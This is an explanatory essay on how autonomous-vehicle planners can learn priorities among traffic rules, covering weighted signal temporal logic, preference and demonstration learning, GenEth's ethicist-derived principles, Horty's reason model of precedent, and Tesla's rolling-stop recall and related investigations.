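Weighted signal temporal logic allows trade-offs while keeping one kind of safety guarantee. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, such as "the speed always stays at or below 45 km/h". Each statement's robustness is a number that is positive if the drive satisfies the statement and negative if it doesn't. Robustness also measures how close a compliant drive came to a violation, whereas a violation score is zero for every compliant drive.

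| Part of the formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Speed at most 45, at one moment | 45 minus the speed |
| Always A | The lowest value of A over time |
| Eventually A | The highest value of A over time |
| A and B | The lower of the two values |
| A or B | The higher of the two values |
| Not A | The value of A with its sign reversed |

With a speed limit of 45 km/h, a car that drives at 40, 43 and then 44 km/h satisfies the speed rule with a robustness of 1, its smallest margin below the limit. If its top speed is 47 km/h instead, the robustness is −2.

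The weighted version multiplies each part by a positive weight before taking the highest or lowest value. For a formula that requires both the correct side and enough clearance, the result is

min(w₁ × side margin, w₂ × clearance margin).

In choice 1, weights of 2 and 1 give the straying drive −0.4 and the other drive −0.8, so straying wins. In choice 2, the values are −3 and −0.1, so staying wins. The formula therefore fits both choices, as the weighted score did, but it counts only the worst weighted margin, so several small breaches don't add up.

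Multiplying by a positive weight never changes a number's sign, so a drive that satisfies the whole formula ranks above one that breaks it, whatever weights are learned from the data. This holds even if every person in the data preferred the drive that broke the rules.

But this guarantee doesn't cover the situations where a car needs a priority ordering. When every available drive breaks some rule, every drive has negative robustness, and the weights alone determine which one the car chooses. For example, a car that must either hit an obstacle or cross a double solid line would hit the obstacle if the weight on collisions were small enough. To rule that out, engineers still have to put collisions in a separate rule with strict priority.

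### Learning the weights from comparisons

In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) looked for weights that give the preferred drive the higher robustness in as many pairs as possible. They tested two simulated scenarios, stopping at a stop sign and approaching a pedestrian on a crossing. For each scenario, eight people compared fifty pairs of rule-following drives. The researchers fitted each person's weights to 35 pairs and tested them on the other 15, repeating this with ten random splits.

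Their simplest method tried 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the best. It predicted 77.0% of the test choices at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing. A Bradley-Terry model scored 75.7% and 88.4%, and a support vector machine, another standard classifier, scored 76.7% and 88.7%. With so few people, these gaps are too small to favour any of the methods.

The researchers then took models fitted to one participant's choices among rule-following drives and tested them on 100 pairs, each containing a rule-following drive and a rule-breaking one. The temporal logic model chose the rule-following drive in all 100 pairs, the Bradley-Terry model in 40 and the support vector machine in 31. The temporal logic model's perfect score follows from its mathematics, so the test is informative only about the other two. After training on fifty pairs that included a rule-breaking drive, the Bradley-Terry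 model scored 87% and the support vector machine 100%. An engineer could also get a perfect score from either model by discarding rule-breaking drives first.

All the drives that people compared followed the rules, so the weights describe how people like a car to follow them, such as how early it should brake. They can't show which rule people would rather have the car break. Many of the weights also apply to moments in time instead of rules.

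Random search may miss the best weights. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) turns the problem into one that standard software can solve exactly, given enough time. This is difficult because weights at different levels of a formula multiply each other. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, but only positive numbers have logarithms, so the method first removes every part whose sign differs from that of the whole formula. These parts can be removed because they can't affect the result, whatever their weights, just as A can't when a drive satisfies "A or B" only through B.

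In their simulated robot experiment, the robot had to visit one of two regions and then a third while avoiding an unsafe area. The researchers generated ten routes, formed five pairs and made up three sets of preferences: an original set, one with a single answer reversed, and one with all five reversed. Each set led to a visibly different route. They present this as evidence that the method responds to small changes in preference, but it also means that one mistaken answer out of five can change the robot's route.

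The Formula 1 experiment used the finishing orders at Monza in 2021, 2022 and 2024 to learn weights, then used those weights to predict the 2025 order. The formula combined laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. A second version left out lap times. The table shows the percentage of pairs of cars that each method ordered correctly. For random search, this is the average over 1,000 runs.

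| Cars and formula | Random search, training | Random search, 2025 | Exact method, training | Exact method, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only, full formula | 86.7 | 82.5 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| All cars, full formula | 81.2 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Finishers only, no lap times | 86.7 | 82.5 | 93.9 | 81.7 |
| All cars, no lap times | 81.3 | 78.9 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

The exact method fitted the training races better every time, though it ran for up to four hours and so may not have reached the optimum. It predicted the 2025 race better only once, and did much worse in the last row.

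The learned order of importance also depended on which cars were included. Among finishers, starting position mattered most and laps completed least, but with all cars included, lap times ranked first and laps completed second. Finishers complete nearly all of a race's laps, so their data held little evidence of how much finishing matters. A dataset of uneventful driving could similarly make a safety rule look unimportant.

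### Preferences that a formula cannot express

Weights may fit badly because people are inconsistent or because the formula cannot express what they want. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) studies the second possibility. In its example, a formula requires two conditions, and four trajectories satisfy both with these margins.

| Trajectory | Margin on condition 1 | Margin on condition 2 |
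|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8 |

There are 24 ways to rank four trajectories. The paper lists seven that some choice of weights can produce, but only six are possible with the margins above. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, and the ranking changes five times as that ratio grows, at 1/16, 1/4, 1, 4 and 16.

None of the six puts both lopsided trajectories, 1 and 4, above both balanced ones, because the score depends on the worst weighted margin. A weighted sum, by contrast, cannot rank a balanced trajectory first with any positive weights. With equal weights, it gives the lopsided trajectories 8.125 and the balanced ones 2.5. Choosing either structure therefore rules out some preferences before anyone collects data.

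Joining the formula to a copy of itself with "or" makes all 24 rankings possible, but joining the copies with "and" doesn't help. The same trajectories satisfy the "or" formula as the original, but it has more weights to adjust. These weights are harder to interpret because each condition appears twice and may have a high weight in one place and a low one in the other.

Karagulle and colleagues also developed a test for whether a formula can produce every ranking of a given set of trajectories. The robot task's formula failed the test on a set of 12 similar routes. Failing doesn't prove that some ranking is impossible, because the test can miss formulas that would work. For the same formula, they found a set of 45 trajectories that it can rank in every possible order, but a real robot might not be able to follow all 45. The safety guarantee is that no choice of weights can rank a rule-breaking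 trajectory above a compliant one, so a set that contains both always has some impossible rankings.

### Learning from recorded driving

Recorded driving is more realistic than simulated videos, and companies already have a great deal of it. When researchers apply inverse reinforcement learning to it, the reward they infer is often, as Helou and colleagues explain, a weighted sum of features that engineers have chosen,

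w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_kφ_k,

where each φ measures something such as speed or distance from the lane centre. A typical method starts with a guess at the weights and finds the drive that scores best under them. It then compares that drive with the recorded one, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats.

Suppose a log shows a driver crossing the centre line by 0.2 m to pass an obstacle with enough clearance. The log doesn't contain the alternatives, so the software has to construct them. If the only alternative was to stay in lane and pass with 0.8 m too little clearance, the driver's weights satisfy 0.2a < 0.8b, as in choice 1. Setting a = 0 also satisfies this inequality, so the log is consistent with a driver who gives no weight to staying on the correct side of the road.

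Now suppose the software also includes waiting 20 seconds behind the obstacle as an option, which breaks neither rule. Because the driver didn't wait, the software infers that the driver considered losing 20 seconds of progress worse than going 0.2 m over the line. But the driver may never have thought of waiting, or may have had an impatient lorry close behind, so the inferred priority may not be the driver's own.

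Some methods avoid constructing alternatives. *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2022) instead assumes that demonstrators' intentions show in their performance, and infers a partial order from how well each demonstration satisfies each rule. A drive that scores 0.9 on pedestrian clearance, 0.5 on lane keeping and 0.1 on the speed limit counts as evidence for that order of priority. The method averages the differences between scores over all the demonstrations and drops the small ones. The paper reports that the results matched participants' own rankings in a simulated driving task.

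On real roads, however, a driver may score well on a rule because it was easy to follow. On an empty street, for example, a driver stays far from pedestrians without trying. But a driver who watches the speedometer to stay at exactly the limit has no margin, so the method would rank the speed limit low.

The ordering also stops being strict when the method turns it into weights. Each rule's weight is the number of rules minus the number that outrank it, so four rules ranked one after another get weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. These weights are much too close together to imitate strict priority. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) uses the same weights to score demonstrations.

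The exact method that Karagulle and colleagues used for Formula 1 also accepts demonstrations, but these may reveal little about the right weights. One objective the paper proposes for them is to maximize total robustness, with an upper limit on each weight. If every demonstration follows the rules, raising a weight can never lower that total, so setting every weight to its limit always maximizes it, whatever the drivers did. The result can depend on the data only if the objective has an additional term, such as a penalty on large weights.

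### Learning readable rules with FLoRA

Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan (*FLoRA*, 2025) face the same problem when they learn rules from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving. They start with 63 conditions, such as having a safe time to collision, and 20 properties of the planned drive, such as comfortable acceleration. A network learns whether each condition or property must hold always or eventually, whether to negate it, and whether to join it to others with "and" or "or". After training, they keep the strongest option for each choice and simplify the result into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the drive must do this".

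Under three of the learned rules, the car must always stay in the drivable area, must drive comfortably if its time to collision is always safe, and may exceed the speed limit only if it overtakes at some point. The last two resemble priorities that depend on the situation, because the car may sacrifice comfort when a collision threatens and exceed the speed limit when it overtakes. These exceptions are part of the rules, so no separate priority ordering is needed.

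All the recorded drives count as good examples, so a trivial formula that accepts everything, such as "in lane or not in lane", fits them perfectly. Xiong and colleagues prevent this by applying two constant pressures during training, one that tightens the thresholds and one that favours "and" over "or". When they switched off either pressure, all the rules learned in ten runs on car-following scenes were trivial, compared with none at the settings they chose.

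The researchers argue that these pressures remove only spurious rules, because the data keep reinforcing the genuine ones. That works only for behaviour that occurs often enough. In scenes with little overtaking, the exception for overtaking sometimes disappeared, leaving a plain speed limit. If drivers rarely need an exception, the method can't distinguish it from something they would never do. The researchers also chose the strength of the two pressures, which helps determine how strict the rules become.

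Thresholds are easier to learn from recordings, because drivers show the range of behaviour they find normal. FLoRA's learned limit for forward acceleration was 1.1, close to the 1.23 from an earlier user study, and its limits for braking and turning were similarly close. But the limit for acceleration to the right varied widely between runs, with an average of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.51.

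The researchers also used the rules to choose among 15 candidate drives at a time in simulation. On nuPlan's scale from 0 to 1, the learned rules scored 0.92 when other cars followed their recorded paths and 0.93 when they reacted, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 for rules written by experts. With reacting cars, the learned rules did better in six of nine types of scene and worse in one, driving near vulnerable road users. nuPlan's designers chose how its score combines safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort, so a high score means that the rules select good drives by the designers' standard, which may differ from the priorities of the drivers in the recordings.

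Engineers could use recordings to set thresholds, such as a normal following distance, and comparisons to learn which rule should take priority in conflicts that drivers rarely meet.

### Signs that strict priority is wrong for two rules

If two drives differ on only two rules, the sizes of the breaches don't matter under strict priority. Researchers can test this by keeping one drive's clearance shortfall fixed and moving the other drive further over the line until people stop preferring it. They then repeat the test with a different shortfall. In the shared example, the models predict the following limits.

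| Model | Straying accepted to avoid a 0.4 m shortfall | Straying accepted to avoid a 0.8 m shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority, correct side first | None | None |
| Strict priority, clearance first | Any amount | Any amount |
| Weights of 2 and 1 | Up to 0.2 m | Up to 0.4 m |
| Threshold of 0.3 m | Up to 0.3 m | Up to 0.3 m |
| Ordering that depends on traffic | Any amount on an empty road, none with a vehicle coming | The same |

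Each person should answer the whole series, because pooled votes can hide the fact that each person follows a strict ordering of their own.

Existing data can also suggest that a strict ordering is a poor fit. An engineer can take all the pairs of drives on which the higher and lower rules disagree and sort them by how much the drives differ on the higher rule. If the ordering is mostly wrong where that difference is tiny and mostly right where it is large, a threshold may be enough. If it is also wrong for larger differences whenever the lower rule is severely breached, people are probably trading the two rules off. Errors that cluster in one kind of traffic situation suggest that the priority depends on context.

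A strict ordering may also be the wrong choice if the planner accepts a large breach of one rule to avoid a negligible breach of another, as when Xiao and colleagues' procedure failed a drive because of a hundredth of a point. Engineers should check the violation scores before they change the structure, since a badly chosen clearance distance can produce the same signs. Strict priority suits a pair of rules if no realistic breach of the lower rule would change people's choices, even if other rules need weights. This seems likely when the alternative to crossing a line is hitting a pedestrian.

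## Learning priorities from experts' verdicts on single cases

One competent judge could decide whether a car should cross a line to avoid hitting a pedestrian, so an engineer hardly needs thousands of votes to learn which rule comes first in that case. The judge could also name the rule that decided the case, which is useful because several rules could often explain the same choice. From a few such verdicts, an engineer can build a partial order that covers the conflicts somebody has thought about and leaves the rest open.

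### How GenEth codes a case

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that infers ethical principles from an ethicist's verdicts. In one example, a driver is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something, and the car must either take control or leave the driver alone.

The example has five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. Each action gets a whole number on each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Suppose the driver is weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking over scores 1 on lane keeping and −1 on autonomy, while leaving the driver alone scores −1 and 1. The ethicist says the car should take over. The program then subtracts the other action's scores from the preferred action's and records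 the differences, 2 on lane keeping and −2 on autonomy.

The Andersons coded six cases in this way.

| Situation | Verdict | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver weaves, nothing ahead | Take over | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
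| Driver brakes for a hay bale, with a car close behind | Take over | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Driver speeds greatly for no apparent reason | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Driver fails to brake for a person ahead | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

### From six verdicts to a principle

GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that finds logical rules to fit positive and negative examples. The verdicts are the positive examples, and the program reverses each one to get a negative example. It starts with a principle under which any action is preferable to any other. Then it raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle rejects every reversed verdict. If a real verdict no longer passes, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it.

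After the lane-change case, the principle only needs to require a difference of at least −1 on autonomy, which excludes the reversed verdict because its difference is −2. This principle fails on the weaving case in two ways. It rejects the real verdict, which has a difference of −2 on autonomy, so the program adds a new clause that accepts any action at least one point better on lane keeping. It also accepts the reversed verdict, so the program adds to the old clause a requirement that the difference on lane keeping be at least −1.

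With all six cases entered, an action is preferable to the alternative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

1. It does at least one point better on staying in lane.
2. It does at least one point better on preventing collisions.
3. It does at least one point better on preventing harm.
4. It does at least one point better on the speed limit and no more than one point worse on harm.
5. It does no more than one point worse on lane keeping, autonomy, the speed limit and harm.

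Anyone can check this principle against the verdicts by hand. For instance, the reckless driver meets condition 4 and the lane change meets condition 5, but the paper mistakenly lists them the other way round.

The Andersons chose clauses over weights partly because, in earlier work on medical ethics, they had proved that simple weights could not capture how duties interact. However, simple weights do fit all six driving verdicts, with a weight of 2 each on lane keeping and harm and 1 on each of the other three duties.

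### Conflicts the driving principle does not settle

When the car must either cross a double solid line or hit an obstacle, crossing meets condition 2 because it does better on preventing collisions, and hitting the obstacle meets condition 1 because it does better on staying in lane. Each action is therefore preferable to the other, which counts as equal preference in GenEth. *GenEth* contains no verdict on such a conflict, since in its lane-change case the car ends up in the other lane whichever action it takes.

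The same check works for every pair of duties. Suppose two actions differ on only two duties, with one action doing two points better on the first and the other doing two points better on the second.

| Duties in conflict | Action the principle prefers |
|---|---|
| Harm against autonomy | Preventing harm |
| Harm against the speed limit | Preventing harm |
| Speed limit against autonomy | Keeping to the limit |
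| Lane keeping against autonomy | Staying in lane |
| Lane keeping against collisions, harm or the speed limit | Either |
| Collisions against harm, autonomy or the speed limit | Either |

A strict ordering inferred from the same verdicts would have the same gaps. The hospital verdict shows that harm or autonomy outranks the speed limit. The verdict on reckless speeding shows that the speed limit outranks autonomy, so harm must outrank the speed limit. The weaving verdict puts lane keeping above autonomy. The hay bale verdict adds nothing definite, because harm alone could explain it. The six verdicts therefore rank four of the ten pairs.

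GenEth treats the other six pairs as equal, although nobody judged them to be. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), a later formal account of such principles, says that in such cases there is no ethical justification for choosing one action over the other. But here the justification is missing only because nobody has given a verdict. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything and expect more cases to refine the principle. The program can also suggest what kind of case to enter next. A verdict in favour of swerving round the obstacle would force GenEth to tighten condition 1, for example by requiring that the action not do much worse on collisions.

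### The test against five ethicists

A system can generalize from a few verdicts when there are few duties. Anderson, Anderson and Armen tested an earlier system, MedEthEx, on a medical dilemma with 18 possible combinations of three duties. From four training cases, the system learned a principle that covered the other 14.

To test GenEth, the Andersons put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists. The questions covered assisted driving, medication reminders, search and rescue, and whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the program's. On every question, at least three of the five agreed with it.

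One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85%. The majorities also depend on that person more than the paper suggests. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with at most two on any question, so six questions had two each, and on those six the other four ethicists split evenly.

About 60% of the questions came from the training cases. On these, the program was bound to repeat the verdicts it had learned from, so the test measured whether other ethicists shared those verdicts. Only two of the eight driving questions were new, and neither involved a conflict between staying in the lane and avoiding a collision. One was about a driver slightly over the speed limit, and the other was the hay bale case without the car behind.

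### Ranking the reason above what it defeated

In GenEth, the ethicist specifies which features matter, to what degree, and which action is better, but not which feature decided the case. Judges usually do explain which feature was decisive, and the philosopher John Horty has worked out what their explanations imply. His *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) studies how earlier decisions in common-law systems limit later courts while leaving them some freedom to respond to new circumstances.

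In his "reason model", a past case consists of the facts, the outcome and the reason for it. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines the reason as a set of facts favouring the winning side that the judge considers sufficient to outweigh all the facts favouring the losing side. The decision therefore ranks this reason above those opposing facts taken together. Later decisions must be consistent with that ranking, so a court may not let the same opposing facts defeat the same reason. It may "distinguish" the earlier case and decide differently if a new fact favours the side that lost before, or if part of the original reason is missing.

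If a judge gives no reason, every factor favoring the winning side has to count as part of the reason. Horty calls this the result model. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that under this model, a past decision binds a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the same side. A stated reason therefore lets one verdict settle more cases, but it also gives the judge more chance to be wrong, since a reason that sounds right in one case may fail in another.

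The model applies to driving if each rule on which two drives differ counts as a fact in favour of the drive that complies with it better.

### Three verdicts about a solid line

Suppose an expert judges three situations on a road with a solid centre line. The four initial rules are clearance from cyclists, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

In the first situation, the car comes up behind a cyclist. It can cross the line and pass with enough room, or brake sharply and squeeze past in its lane. Both take about the same time. Crossing is better for clearance and comfort but worse for lane keeping. The expert prefers crossing because the cyclist needs the room. This reason shows that the expert ranks clearance above lane keeping. Without it, ranking comfort above lane keeping could have explained the verdict just as well.

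Next the car is behind a slow tractor. Overtaking would save time but mean crossing the solid line. The expert says to stay behind, because saving time doesn't justify that. This ranks lane keeping above progress, so clearance now outranks progress too.

Then a broken-down van blocks the lane. The other side of the road is clear, and the expert says to cross the line and make progress. Under these four rules alone, the van and tractor cases are identical, since crossing gains progress and loses lane keeping in both. But the tractor verdict ranked lane keeping above progress, and the van verdict reverses that order. A program that keeps track of the reasons can detect the contradiction at once.

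The expert could withdraw one of the verdicts. More likely, the expert will point out that the tractor was moving and the van isn't, so a car that waits behind the van may never get anywhere. That adds a fifth rule, avoiding blockage, which favours crossing only in the van case. Both verdicts can then stand, because the expert's reason for crossing is to avoid blockage rather than to make progress.

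| Pair of rules | Priority | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance and lane keeping | Clearance first | Cyclist |
| Lane keeping and progress | Lane keeping first | Tractor |
| Blockage and lane keeping | Blockage first | Van |
| Clearance and progress | Clearance first | Cyclist and tractor |
| Blockage and progress | Blockage first | Van and tractor |
| Clearance and blockage | Unranked | No verdict |
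| Comfort and each of the other four | Unranked | No verdict |

Five of the ten pairs remain unranked. If a cyclist is standing next to the van and the car can get past only by driving too close, the ordering doesn't determine whether the car should go or wait. That would be a good case to put to the expert next.

The new fact has to favour crossing, so the colour of the van wouldn't count. But road situations differ in so many ways that an expert who wants to avoid following an earlier verdict can usually find such a fact. An ordering with a new exception for every awkward case would give little guidance in the next one.

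GenEth also treats contradictions as a sign that the description of the cases is incomplete. If two cases look the same but get opposite verdicts, the ethicist must add a feature or use a wider range of degrees. So the expert might instead have said that the van delays the car far more than the tractor does. That would also remove the contradiction, but progress would then outrank lane keeping once the delay was long enough, so neither would have strict priority over the other. To distinguish the two explanations, the expert could judge a case in which a tractor delays the car by ten minutes. If blockage is what matters, the car should still stay behind the tractor.

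### Building up a machine's priorities piecemeal

In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argues that courts are best thought of as producing a shared priority ordering on legal reasons piece by piece. Different courts add to it as they decide the cases before them.

Ilaria Canavotto and Horty propose that machines could acquire their norms in the same way. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023) applies the idea to a robot childminder. For a car, engineers could begin with the priorities they are sure of and ask experts for a verdict when a new kind of conflict appears in simulation.

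Thoelke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason model*, argues that writing norms by hand in a logical language and having a program learn them from data each lack desirable properties, such as scalability or transparency. The reason model is a candidate for combining the two approaches. However, Canavotto's childminder example is only an illustration, and we can learn little from it about how many verdicts a car would need. According to the Vienna research fund WWTF, a project by Horty, Agata Ciabattoni and Cristinel Mateis aims to make norms such as road traffic codes usable by AI, partly by deriving complex norms from simple decisions.

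Experts' verdicts could help with vague traffic rules as well as with priorities. *Normative Reasoning for AI*, by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, includes a summary by Louise Dennis of work on turning the UK Highway Code into formal rules. The Code tells drivers to be considerate to other road users. An engineer has to decide what counts as considerate before scoring violations of that rule, and verdicts on particular cases are a natural way to decide.

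### Choosing experts over crowds

*Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contrasts GenEth's use of expert review with the Moral Machine, a website that collects the public's opinions on ethical dilemmas. The Andersons prefer experts because they want machines to follow principles that ethicists agree on. They expect more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat each other.

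Unlike a crowd that only picks videos, an expert can consider a conflict that few drivers ever meet, explain the verdict, and revise it when someone points out a contradiction. But the votes in Helou and colleagues' study revealed that experts had scored a clearance rule badly, and a single expert who made the same mistake would have passed it on to the car.

It is also unclear who the experts should be. The Andersons turn to ethicists, but a driving examiner, a traffic judge or a cyclist who rides to work every day may know more about what happens on the road. Ethicists may be better at spotting when two verdicts conflict. A panel could include all of them, but there would be more disagreement.

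The Andersons respond to the worry about disagreement by holding that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. They also argue that GenEth shows whether ethicists disagree because they see different features, give them different degrees or weigh them differently. This second reply is convincing. If two experts both want to protect the cyclist but judge the gap differently, the clearance score needs improving and the priority can stay as it is.

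The first reply works for a driver-assistance system, which can leave the decision to the driver, but not for a driverless car. A driverless car can sometimes stop, but stopping behind the broken-down van is one of the options in dispute, so someone has to choose a priority even if the ethicists don't agree on one.

A collection of verdicts can still be useful when some of them contradict each other. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops a version of the reason model that does not assume past decisions are consistent, and argues that it still behaves sensibly. For a car, that would let engineers keep the priorities on which experts agree while they sort out the rest. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024) instead learns weights from cases, which gives up strict priority. It reports that the method can handle inconsistent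 data, with at least 95% accuracy under reasonable circumstances and at least 80% when the training data cover only a small share of the possible cases.

Other researchers doubt that an ethical verdict should bind later ones at all. *Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics* (2026) treats past cases as the basis for arguments that better arguments can defeat. That seems right for the people who maintain the ordering, who should be able to overturn a bad early verdict, but the car needs a definite answer in the second or two before it reaches an obstacle.

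All of these methods depend on how someone describes the cases, and small choices in the description can change what the car does. In the case of the driver slightly over the speed limit, the car takes over under GenEth's principle if leaving the driver alone scores −1 on the speed limit and taking over scores 1, as in the hospital case. If someone scores such a small excess 0 instead of −1, both actions pass and the principle favors neither. The Andersons handle time and probability in whatever part of the system calculates the scores, not in the principle. An ethicist could therefore approve every clause of the principle and still be surprised by what the car does, because an engineer chose the numbers that the clauses compare.

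## Checking whether the ordering copies preferences nobody has examined

A learned ordering can fit its data well and still be one that a car shouldn't follow. It may misrepresent what people prefer. People may drive in ways they wouldn't defend if asked. Or they may defend a priority that others, such as the pedestrians who bear the risk, have good reason to reject. Each fault needs a different remedy, and more of the same data helps only with the first.

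| What went wrong | How it comes to light | What can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads people | Its choices contradict clear votes | Better data, a better model or a priority set by hand |
| People do what they wouldn't defend | Drivers criticise what recordings show them doing | Asking for judgments instead of copying behaviour |
| People defend what others have reason to reject | Those who bear the risk object, and their reasons hold up | Argument and an accountable decision |

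### A model that preferred hitting the pedestrian

In one pair from the Reasonable Crowd data, one drive hits a pedestrian and the other hits a vehicle. Helou and colleagues report that 29 of 34 annotators preferred the drive that hit the vehicle. If the annotators had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 26,000 times. Yet logistic regression and the random forest, both trained on the crowd's answers, ranked the drive that hit the pedestrian higher.

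The crowd's view was clear, so the error came from the fitted models. Helou and colleagues don't trace the cause, but the rarity of such collisions may be part of it. Their logistic regression penalizes large weights to keep the model from fitting noise. If few pairs involve a rule, giving it a large weight may not improve the fit enough to offset the penalty.

Suppose people always prefer the drive without a collision. Five pairs differ only in whether the car hits a pedestrian, and 100 differ only in whether it hits a vehicle. Every collision scores 1. For each rule, training picks the weight w that minimizes

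n × ln(1 + e^(−w)) + w²/2,

where n is the number of pairs and the second term is the penalty. The pedestrian rule gets a weight of about 1.2 and the vehicle rule about 3.4. The model now treats hitting a vehicle as nearly three times as bad as hitting a pedestrian, although nobody ever compared the two. Adding one pair that does compare them, in which people choose to hit the vehicle, moves the weights only to about 1.6 and 3.2.

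Helou and colleagues mention that training could give more weight to pairs with collisions. That might fix this pair, but someone would have to choose how much. If people instead rank pedestrian collisions above vehicle collisions by hand, as in the experts' rulebook, that order applies to every pair.

Engineers would not have found the problem from the agreement rate, because one pair in 1,682 changes it by only 0.06 percentage points. They need to pick out the pairs with the worst possible outcomes and compare the model's choice with the votes on each one.

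### A rolling stop that engineers wrote

Many drivers slow down at a stop sign without quite stopping, and Tesla once programmed its cars to do the same. In October 2020, it sent the feature to drivers testing Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. The feature let the car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (about 9 km/h).

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists seven conditions, and the car stopped completely unless all of them were met. The driver had to switch the feature on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop, below 5.6 mph and with sufficient visibility. It also had to detect no relevant moving cars near the intersection and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

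Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then decided to disable the feature on all 53,822 affected vehicles. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused.

This priority depended on the situation, ranking progress above a complete stop whenever all seven conditions held. Engineers had written it down rather than learned it from data, so the regulator could discuss its exact terms with the company, and one software update removed it.

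A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta. Fortune (2023) reported that the recall notice included not coming to a complete stop among its examples of unsafe behaviour around intersections. The behaviour alone doesn't show why it happened, since a car can fail to stop because of written code, a learned habit or a sign it didn't detect.

### How a car could learn to roll through

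By then Tesla was moving from written rules towards imitation. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, quoted in Greenspun (2023), the older software used hundreds of thousands of lines of code to apply rules such as stopping at a red light. The new planner was a neural network that chose a path based on what people had done in similar situations. InsideEVs reported that when Musk demonstrated it, he said the car had no line of code for stopping at a stop sign.

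Tesla trained the network only on clips in which human graders thought the driver had handled the situation well. Musk told the graders to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

That filter removes only what graders recognise as bad. The graders are passengers awarding stars, and few of them would mark a driver down for rolling through an empty intersection. Suppose 900 of 1,000 clips at stop signs show a rolling stop, and graders reject 100 clips for harsh braking. If harsh braking is equally common in clips with and without a rolling stop, 90% of the remaining clips still show one. The network cannot distinguish a habit that drivers would defend from one they have never thought about.

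Isaacson writes in his biography that more than 95% of people creep through stop signs. A biography is a poor source for a traffic statistic, but official counts show that drivers can break a traffic rule nearly as often as they keep it. In Great Britain in 2022, the Department for Transport's automatic counters at sites with free-flowing traffic recorded about 45% of cars over the limit on motorways and about half on 30 mph roads. A planner that copied those drivers would often speed.

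Drivers also break rules that they say matter. In a US survey published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in 2019, about 85% of drivers called running a red light very dangerous, but nearly a third admitted to having done so in the past month when they could have stopped safely. Both figures are self-reports, and people tend to underreport their own violations. An ordering inferred from these drivers' behaviour would differ from one based on their stated judgments.

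Some of Tesla's departures from traffic rules may have come from instructions rather than unnoticed habits. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* describes Business Insider's interviews with 17 current and former workers who labelled Tesla's training videos. According to the passage that Quartz quotes, some said they were told to ignore signs banning U-turns or right turns on red, so that the system would not learn to obey them. One former worker thought the aim was to make the car drive like a human. If these accounts are right, somebody decided that driving like a human takes priority over obeying certain signs, and the decision went into labelling instructions that neither drivers nor regulators would normally see.

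Speeding is similarly hard to trace to one cause. In a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026), five former labellers said clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and others above them treated as a low priority. One said cars regularly exceeded limits by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a more aggressive "Mad Max" mode, so some of the speeding may reflect a design choice. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not answer its detailed questions.

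### What regulators have found since

NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.88 million Teslas (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). It began with six reports of cars that ran a red light and crashed, and injuries occurred in four of the crashes, according to Carrier Management (2025). By December, NHTSA had 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 reports that companies must file after certain crashes (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

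That letter defines the alleged defect as including red-light violations, driving into opposing lanes, misusing lanes and disobeying signals or signs at railway crossings, but it doesn't mention rolling stops.

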